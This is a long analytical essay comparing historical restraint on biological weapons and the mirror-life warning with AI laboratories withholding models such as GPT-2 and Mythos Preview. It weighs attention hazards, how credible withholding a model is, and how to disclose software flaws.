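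When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he made them sound unattractive. He said their consequences were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, Jonathan Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". Secret trials had shown that the weapons were fairly predictable, and the diseases in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon was trying to persuade poorer countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort. A laboratory that calls its model too dangerous to release gives rivals the opposite impression, that the capability is powerful and worth having.

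Politics mattered too. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism, much of it from opposition to the Vietnam War. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted extensive publicity for any renunciation. He thought past inconsistency had left the public with a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity", according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

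### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet government opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. They signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

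At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. After the signing, the programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them in civilian ministries or a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of weapons material within a year of an order. Western governments got their first detailed account in October 1989, when the director of a major facility defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

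### Why the Soviet Union expanded

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that the Soviets already believed the United States had never stopped its biological weapons programme. Wampler gives some grounds for suspicion. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said publicly that germ weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The secret order behind Nixon's statement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed research into offensive uses when planners needed it to design defences.

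In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in breach of Nixon's order. This may have confirmed Soviet suspicions, but it came more than three years after the Soviet decision of 1971 and so cannot explain it. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme. Much of what historians know comes from interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, who had reason to remember their work as a response to a threat. Some of them probably distrusted the United States, but the evidence that distrust drove the decision is weak.

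American intelligence agencies also gave the Soviet government false grounds for distrust. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how they used double agents, including the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, to claim that the United States still had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg explains that the FBI and the Army had been misleading Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research since 1965, and continued after Nixon's statement without telling other agencies. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. But as Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) points out, nobody would have believed an American announcement that the earlier intelligence was false.

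Historians have good evidence that the deception took place, but not that it changed Soviet policy. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in 2012 and thought it might have reinforced existing suspicions. By 2014, after interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg had concluded that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He also notes that it does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Its absence is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier, since later officials had little reason to record why the programme had grown. The deception ended only months before the expansion, so it could have contributed, but nobody has produced a document or witness linking the two.

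The evidence better supports bureaucratic momentum, at least as an explanation of why the Soviet programme lasted. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials who managed military industry. Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about it. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the men who had run it, but they stayed in their posts. If fear of the United States had been the main motive, the programme should have lost support as relations improved after 1985.

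Even if momentum kept the Soviet programme going, some political leaders knew about it. Kremlin papers in the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers took part in discussions about concealing it under Gorbachev. Momentum also doesn't fully explain why the Central Committee chose such a large expansion in 1971. Scientists had a new argument for expanding the programme, because molecular genetics promised weapons that older methods could not produce. Russian archives on the programme remain closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine its purpose.

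American openness about the abandoned programme also helped Soviet scientists imitate it. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed visible American work, and he blames careless publication by the Department of Defense. The American government tried to reclassify many documents in 2001, after they had circulated for decades. A laboratory that withholds a model could make a similar mistake by continuing to publish the methods it used to build the model.

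Ed Regis, whose history Tucker reviewed, called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker considers this too harsh and thinks many more countries would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. Neither can test what would have happened otherwise, but they are judging different effects. The renunciation clearly failed to restrain the Soviet Union, while its effect on the poorer states that had worried Meselson most is much harder to observe.

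### Why restraint is hard to believe

A promise not to build a weapon is easy to make, even for a government that plans to break it. Nixon backed his promise by having the United States destroy its stocks and convert its factories. But the American armed forces hardly wanted the weapons. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any service to buy a germ weapon. The country also still had its nuclear arsenal. A sceptical Soviet official could have thought the United States was giving up little, and known that experienced scientists could rebuild the stocks.

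The decision on toxins shows how exceptions weaken a promise. Kissinger had favoured banning toxins from living organisms while allowing identical ones made by chemists. The two would have been hard to tell apart on a battlefield. In his paper, Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial writer who asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section, on the president's credibility, had mattered to Nixon. Nixon banned both kinds of toxin.

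Forbidden work is also easy to hide when it looks like permitted work. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is cheating. If its spies would find a secret programme 90 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 9 percent. If they would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 41 percent. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment, so years without a discovery provide little reassurance. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

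Inspection could provide better evidence, but inspectors also learn other things. Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman, argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Suppose inspectors need to visit at least 60 percent of a country's military laboratories to be confident that it is not cheating, but visits to more than 40 percent would expose its defences. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer a world without the weapon.

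The conflict is more severe in some places than in others. Years after the treaty, negotiators tried to add inspections to it, and the American drug industry's association opposed visits to factories. The head of Merck, a large drug company, told Meselson that he would have welcomed visits to its factories, because they held few secrets, but would not have opened its research laboratories. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the proposed inspection rules, citing the risk to defensive research and business secrets and doubts that the rules would catch cheating. Russia had agreed in 1992 to open its military biological facilities, but talks on how to do so had collapsed by 1996.

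Even an unverified treaty may restrain some governments. A former Soviet negotiator told Meselson to imagine a committee discussing whether to start a secret programme. Someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. This objection would be less persuasive without a treaty. It does not always prevent a programme, since the Soviet leadership went ahead with one despite the treaty.

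### Making a laboratory's claims believable

Few people doubted in 1969 that the United States had biological weapons. By contrast, a laboratory that announces a withheld AI model has to convince outsiders that the model is dangerous and that the laboratory is really withholding it. Outsiders may believe only one of these claims. Some observers, for example, doubted how capable Anthropic's Mythos Preview was.

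Lost sales are weak evidence of capability if few people would have bought the model anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary model would earn $10 million, but calling it too dangerous to sell would bring publicity worth $30 million. A bluffing laboratory gains $20 million. Now suppose the laboratory must let independent testers publish whatever they find, and they would expose the bluff nine times in ten, at a cost of $50 million in lost trust. The expected penalty is $45 million, so the bluff loses $25 million. A laboratory with a truly dangerous model can accept the same test without fearing that penalty, so accepting it is a costly signal.

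The laboratory could also commit to describing the flaws its model had found once they were repaired, since a laboratory that was bluffing would have nothing impressive to describe.

To show that it is holding the model back, the laboratory needs to face penalties for secret sales or other forbidden uses. It could deposit a large sum with a third party, to be forfeited if auditors found an undisclosed customer. It could release employees from confidentiality agreements that would stop them reporting a breach. It could also give an outside body a veto over new customers, so that it could not quietly change its mind. Deleting the model would be the closest equivalent to destroying a stockpile, but it would end the model's use for defence, and the laboratory could still train another.

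Outside testers can check the model's capability without seeing how the laboratory trained it, although the model's answers may reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Checking that the laboratory is not secretly using the model is more intrusive, because auditors would need to examine customer contracts, internal projects and any computers that could run a copy. They would learn business secrets, and each additional person with access would make theft easier. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI agreements between states, where the access that reassures one side can also reveal weaknesses it might later exploit.

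Software makers need only believe that the model is as capable as the laboratory claims before they start repairs, but rivals also care whether the laboratory is refraining from using it. If they believe the model is powerful but suspect the laboratory is using it to get further ahead, the announcement gives them more reason to hurry. They may be partly right, since a laboratory can withhold a model and still use it internally. The laboratory would do better to state exactly which uses it is giving up than to promise only "defensive" use, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to attack.

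Everyone in a laboratory that announces it is withholding a model also has to give the same account of that decision. The FBI and the Army undermined Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons without most of the government knowing. Sales staff could do similar damage by privately hinting that the right customer could still buy the model, and a later denial might not repair it.

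## Warnings that drew attackers' attention to biological weapons

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda became aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he wrote, had kept voicing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily obtained materials. Meselson had feared this effect.

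The message came to light because Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war against the Taliban, needed to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for two computers that someone had stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes a letter on it that asked the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud to give an interview to a journalist called Karim Touzani. One of the two men who fatally wounded Massoud on 9 September 2001 carried a passport in that name. Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official also confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer, so there is little reason to doubt the files.

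### What al-Qaeda tried

In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna write that Zawahiri and Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, started a weapons project code-named "Yogurt" in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Zawahiri thought the quickest and cheapest approach was to recruit a specialist. Al-Qaeda found a Pakistani microbiologist, who made enquiries in Europe and complained about the lack of money, but he failed to get the bacteria he wanted. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The microbiologist's successor, a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

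By February 2002 American forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan, and their commander reported no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon. An American commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated, though the agencies had known very little about it.

The warnings had misled Zawahiri about how easy the work would be. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money and equipment, had already tried and failed to make an effective anthrax weapon. Even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams of specialists, had to give up some lines of research.

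### Did the warnings cause the interest?

Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to invent this explanation. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

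Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda was interested earlier. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced its interest to 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's organisation, which took formal shape in the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. In 1998, a year before Zawahiri's message, bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on them to a longstanding ambition.

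The two accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted a way to kill large numbers of people and the warnings influenced which method Zawahiri studied. The message is good evidence that the warnings had this smaller effect, but much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons if American officials had said nothing.

### Attention hazard and its relatives

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this effect an attention hazard: the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to a powerful idea or piece of data, even if it is already public. It is one kind of information hazard, which he defines as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes attention hazards from the risk of publishing a method and the risk of spreading an idea, which includes showing that something is possible.

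| Hazard | What an attacker or rival gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | A specific design or method | Klaus Fuchs telling the Soviets how to detonate a plutonium bomb |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or proof that something can work | The Bravo test convincing Soviet physicists that an effective design existed |
| Attention hazard | A reason to pursue something already public | American officials' warnings about germ weapons |

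Attention matters because there are more ways to do harm than an attacker can investigate. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at focusing their discussions on their worst weaknesses, the more useful those discussions are to an enemy. But clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, since people assume that anything worth hiding must be valuable. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

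Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but the warnings Zawahiri remembered were partly false. An exaggerated warning can attract an attacker as well as an accurate one can. It may also waste his time, as it did al-Qaeda's, but nobody issuing a warning should rely on that.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists deliberately drew attention to a danger that few people had considered. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems rely on the fit between such molecules to recognise invaders. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. The scientists thought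 that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and that no countermeasure could prevent widespread harm if they escaped.

Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that scientists rarely warn against a technology that some of them have spent years working towards. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. One participant recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that none of them was an immunologist.

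*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the concern then spread in private. Over dinner in February 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, explained his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted other specialists, hoping that they would find one. By early 2024 a growing group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror life would be catastrophic. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. The public warning came almost three years after the dinner.

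### Why they decided to publish

James Smith, who helped write the warning and now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that the group thought a lot about information hazards. The argument he found most convincing was that scientists were already on course to make mirror life. By that argument, if the group had kept quiet, well-meaning researchers would have continued, and somebody would have noticed the danger later, when there was less time to deal with it or it was too late.

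The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which accompanied the article, opens with the group's reasons for going public. The group accepted that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that this is not always the best way to reduce a threat. But it argued that making mirror bacteria within a decade would require many skilled scientists, a large budget and years of work. Attackers could hardly do this alone, but they might succeed by building on the work of scientists and funders who did not know the danger. A public warning would make those scientists and funders less likely to help by accident. The group also thought the warning contained very little that a malicious reader could use in the near term.

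Smith cited estimates that making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The lower figure is 125,000 times al-Qaeda's maximum budget for Yogurt.

The weakness in this argument is that someone who learns of mirror life today can wait until the technical barrier falls and it becomes cheaper to make. Smith said malicious actors now worry him most, and that AI might shorten the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years. He also noted that several widely discussed forecasts about AI now mention mirror bacteria, so the idea has reached many people who are not biologists. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. Publishing early was therefore a good decision only if institutions use the time to create lasting obstacles.

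### What institutions have done since

Efforts to prevent the creation of mirror life have made some progress. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that several American funders had ruled out paying for research aimed at making it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Nearly 100 people at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

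None of this is a binding ban. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life. Scientists disagree more about research that could lead to it indirectly. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and does not want fear of them to block work on mirror molecules that might become medicines. Others, including Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, doubt the danger itself. Ellington told Ornes that among possible harms to humanity it was "about position 382 on my list".

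Defenders have also begun to prepare in case prevention fails. Adamala and colleagues suggested research on detecting mirror life, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect it.

Private discussions deserve some of the credit for this restraint, along with the public warning. Kate Adamala, the lead author, gave up her own work on mirror cells because of them, according to Zimmer (2024). The group had also briefed some funders before it published. But private discussions reach only the people someone thinks to contact, and a researcher anywhere in the world might have started a mirror life project. As of July 2026, no research group was known to be working on one. We may not know for decades whether the warning also gave someone a harmful idea.

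### When attention does the most harm

Drawing attention to an idea is most dangerous when few people have it, attackers can act on it and defenders cannot. A simple formula, which is not Bostrom's, illustrates this. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker pursues the idea without a warning, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk of a successful attack is *a* × *s*. A warning raises *a* but may lower *s* by prompting defenders to act. It reduces the risk only if it lowers *s* by a larger factor than it raises *a*.

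The numbers below are invented. Each pair gives the figure without a warning and then with one.

| Situation | Chance the attacker pursues the idea | Chance he succeeds if he does | Risk of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few have the idea, attackers are able, defenders are not | 10%, then 90% | 50%, then 50% | 5%, then 45% |
| Most attackers already have the idea | 85%, then 90% | 50%, then 50% | 42.5%, then 45% |
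| Attackers lack the ability | 10%, then 90% | 1%, then 1% | 0.1%, then 0.9% |
| Defenders respond well | 10%, then 90% | 50%, then 5% | 5%, then 4.5% |

If an idea is obscure, defenders have to cut the attacker's chance of success by 89 percent to offset the extra attention a warning brings. If 85 percent of attackers would have pursued the idea anyway, a cut of about 6 percent is enough.

Al-Qaeda's project fits the third row, since the warnings increased its interest in weapons it could not make. Mirror life fits the same row for now but could move to the first if the technology becomes cheap. The group that issued the warning did not expect anyone to defend the world against mirror bacteria once they had spread, so defence here means stopping people from building them.

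### Are software flaws similar?

Software only partly meets the first condition. Criminals already know that they can make money by exploiting software flaws. News that an AI model is good at finding flaws gives few of them a new goal, though it may persuade some to try AI tools. Only the record of attacks since April 2026 can show how many have done so.

The second condition holds much more strongly for software than it did for al-Qaeda. Attackers need a computer and some skill rather than a laboratory and a team of scientists. They cannot use a withheld model, but they can buy access to weaker ones, and these keep improving.

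Defenders are also much better placed, because software makers can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of users. A general announcement about a hacking model therefore falls between the second and fourth rows of the table. It draws a little more attention to a danger that attackers already know about and may lead to many fixes.

A more specific announcement can be much more dangerous. Suppose attackers have time to examine closely only ten of 1,000 programs. If they choose at random, any one program has a 1 percent chance of being examined. If a laboratory says that its model has found a serious, unrepaired flaw in a particular program, nearly every attacker will look there. Without revealing a method, the laboratory has made attackers up to a hundred times more likely to examine that program, and users have no defence until the repair is ready.

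The laboratory can avoid this by telling the software's maker privately and naming the program publicly only after the maker has fixed it. It would do best to follow that rule for every product, because if it withheld names only occasionally, attackers could learn from the omission, just as rivals could learn from missing test scores.

Old equipment is a harder case because some of it will never get a security fix. Announcing that a model is especially good at breaking into ageing hospital machines, for example, would point attackers to targets that their owners can only disconnect or isolate. The laboratory should warn those owners before it describes the ability publicly, although it may have trouble finding them all.

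A laboratory also has to decide how much to say about how easy its model is to use. Defenders may not hurry unless they hear that unskilled people could soon carry out serious attacks, but this is also the kind of message that Zawahiri remembered. The message he remembered was wrong, and al-Qaeda spent more than two years on a project that produced no weapon. If a laboratory says the same about hacking and is right, the attackers it attracts are more likely to succeed.

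## OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019: the first widely publicised withheld language model

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced the language model GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 could write text but could not find software flaws.

### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 could continue any text a user started by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could stay coherent for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

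OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce fake or abusive posts on social media, and write phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

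In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Synced (2019) reported the release of the last version on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Announced the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing larger versions with chosen partners |
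| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Published a model legal agreement for such sharing |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

### Headlines and accusations of hype

The phrase "too dangerous" came from headlines such as Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", not from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. An essay carried by Zeus News joked that GPT-2 might briefly have been a bigger story than President Trump's state of emergency, and described the model as another step on a path the whole field was already following. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found GPT-2 far better than older programs but thought the "too dangerous" headline was overwrought.

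Specialists in language processing were mostly hostile to the decision, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl complained that withholding the model inflated its reputation while stopping anyone from reproducing it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

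Riedl had a good point about incentives. AI researchers usually gave their models away in 2019, so OpenAI lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, and the withholding was weak evidence of what the model could do. The paper, the small version and the partners' studies were better evidence.

### Students rebuild the model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full model. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google lent him the computers for the main training run, which took about a week. He had never worked with this type of model. He planned to publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

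Three OpenAI employees talked with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. But in a passage quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that someone would eventually "create something truly dangerous", and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He wanted it to become normal to delay a release for safety reasons, even when the worry later proved wrong.

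Leahy's copy was also much worse than he had thought. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109.5, according to his *Addendum*. The record before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already published, though someone might have used it to build a better one more quickly. His decision to withhold it therefore probably prevented no harm, and he seems to have valued the decision mainly as an example.

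Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish a full-sized copy in August, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests. Google again provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no experience of language modelling and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They argued that so many people could rebuild GPT-2 that delaying its release offered little protection, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

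OpenAI had withheld its training data, so Gokaslan and Cohen built a substitute dataset. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Anyone could therefore use a model of GPT-2's size about six months after the announcement, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. In its follow-up of 20 August, *GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet published a model of that size, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers had followed OpenAI's example in withholding models. Grover's makers held back their largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator.

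Such restraint is fragile because if several people can each take a step alone, the one least worried about it decides for everyone. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose six groups can publish a model and each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. Persuading one group to hold back, as Shlegeris persuaded Leahy, lowers it only to 41 percent.

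### Did withholding the model encourage copies?

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019. Five years later, he wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that he suspected there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

Clark was comparing withholding GPT-2 with releasing it. OpenAI could also have said nothing about the model. That would have left no claim for others to disprove, and it would not have shown rivals that such a model could be built, which the blogger dynomight thinks helps them more than technical details do. But silence probably would not have delayed rivals much, because other groups were already working on similar models. By August 2019, the chip company NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters.

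Falling training costs would eventually have let others match GPT-2 even if OpenAI had never released it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the model, using 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026 he could train a better model in about three hours for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for a model that costs $40 million to train, matching it five years later would cost about $410,000. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast, although a delay of a few months may still be useful if defenders have a way to use the time.

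### What OpenAI found about misuse

Defenders could do little with the warning about GPT-2, because no patch protects readers against convincing text. The obvious defence was to detect it, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. But OpenAI judged that websites would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. They would need it because people write most posts. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a site's million posts, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time about both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

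OpenAI's partners showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples for the study.

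In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its GPT-2 release announcement. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report, attributes the discussion on malicious forums to media attention. If that is right, announcing that the model was being withheld created a small risk by drawing malicious users' attention to it, but those users made little progress towards misusing it.

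These findings do not show that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary. The public had no full-sized model for most of the nine months, so nobody could observe how people would use one. Criminals also have no reason to disclose that they used a model to write their messages, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The years after the full release are better evidence. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. Misuse also spread only once the tools became very easy to use, whereas OpenAI had imagined an opponent as skilled as itself. He thought the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing poor-quality web pages for money, which OpenAI had not listed. GPT-2 was therefore probably safe to release in February 2019, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that at the time, so withholding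 it may still have been a sensible precaution.

### False alarm or rehearsal?

Critics concluded that OpenAI had raised a false alarm and made later warnings harder to believe. An example with invented numbers shows how much one false alarm can reduce trust. Suppose 20 percent of a careful laboratory's warnings are false, compared with 80 percent of a self-promoting laboratory's, and outsiders think a particular laboratory is equally likely to be either kind. They should give its first warning a 50 percent chance of being true. If that warning proves false, they should raise the chance that the laboratory is self-promoting to 80 percent and give its next warning only a 32 percent chance of being true.

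OpenAI had hedged its warning, which should have limited the damage. But people who saw only the headlines would remember an unhedged claim that turned out to be wrong.

Defenders saw withholding GPT-2 as low-stakes practice for when a laboratory built a more dangerous model. Clark made this case to MIT Technology Review in August 2019, as did Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed research group. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the model deserved the publicity. The engineer Chip Huyen thought that staged release had achieved little, because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

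The precedent had only a modest effect for several years. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that AI companies instead began testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release. However, staged release could fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later. Withholding GPT-2 also had a drawback, if Clark is right that it provoked people into building copies.

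### The argument returns in 2026

People made both arguments again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. Within a day, somebody had posted Slate's 2019 article about GPT-2 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and commenters were mocking AI companies for having exaggerated for years.

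Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the same people of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release". Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted a similar complaint from Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who traced wild claims about AI's destructive power back to the industry's beginnings.

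Others remembered GPT-2 and still took the new warning seriously. *Mythical monster* (2026) recalled that Dario Amodei had asked for time to prepare in 2019 and that no catastrophe followed, but said he might be right this time. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was justified.

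The record of the people involved is a fair reason to ask for more evidence, and Clark had already conceded that OpenAI offered too little in 2019. For example, OpenAI predicted impersonation without running an experiment to show that GPT-2 could do it. A warning about hacking is easier to support, because a software maker can confirm a flaw without trusting the laboratory that reported it. Outsiders who saw such confirmation had much less need to consider who gave the warning.

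It is hard to tell how much the GPT-2 episode damaged Anthropic's credibility. Despite that earlier false alarm, banks and regulators responded to the Mythos announcement within days. The mockery on Hacker News may matter more than it seems, since some of the site's readers maintain the software that needed repairs.

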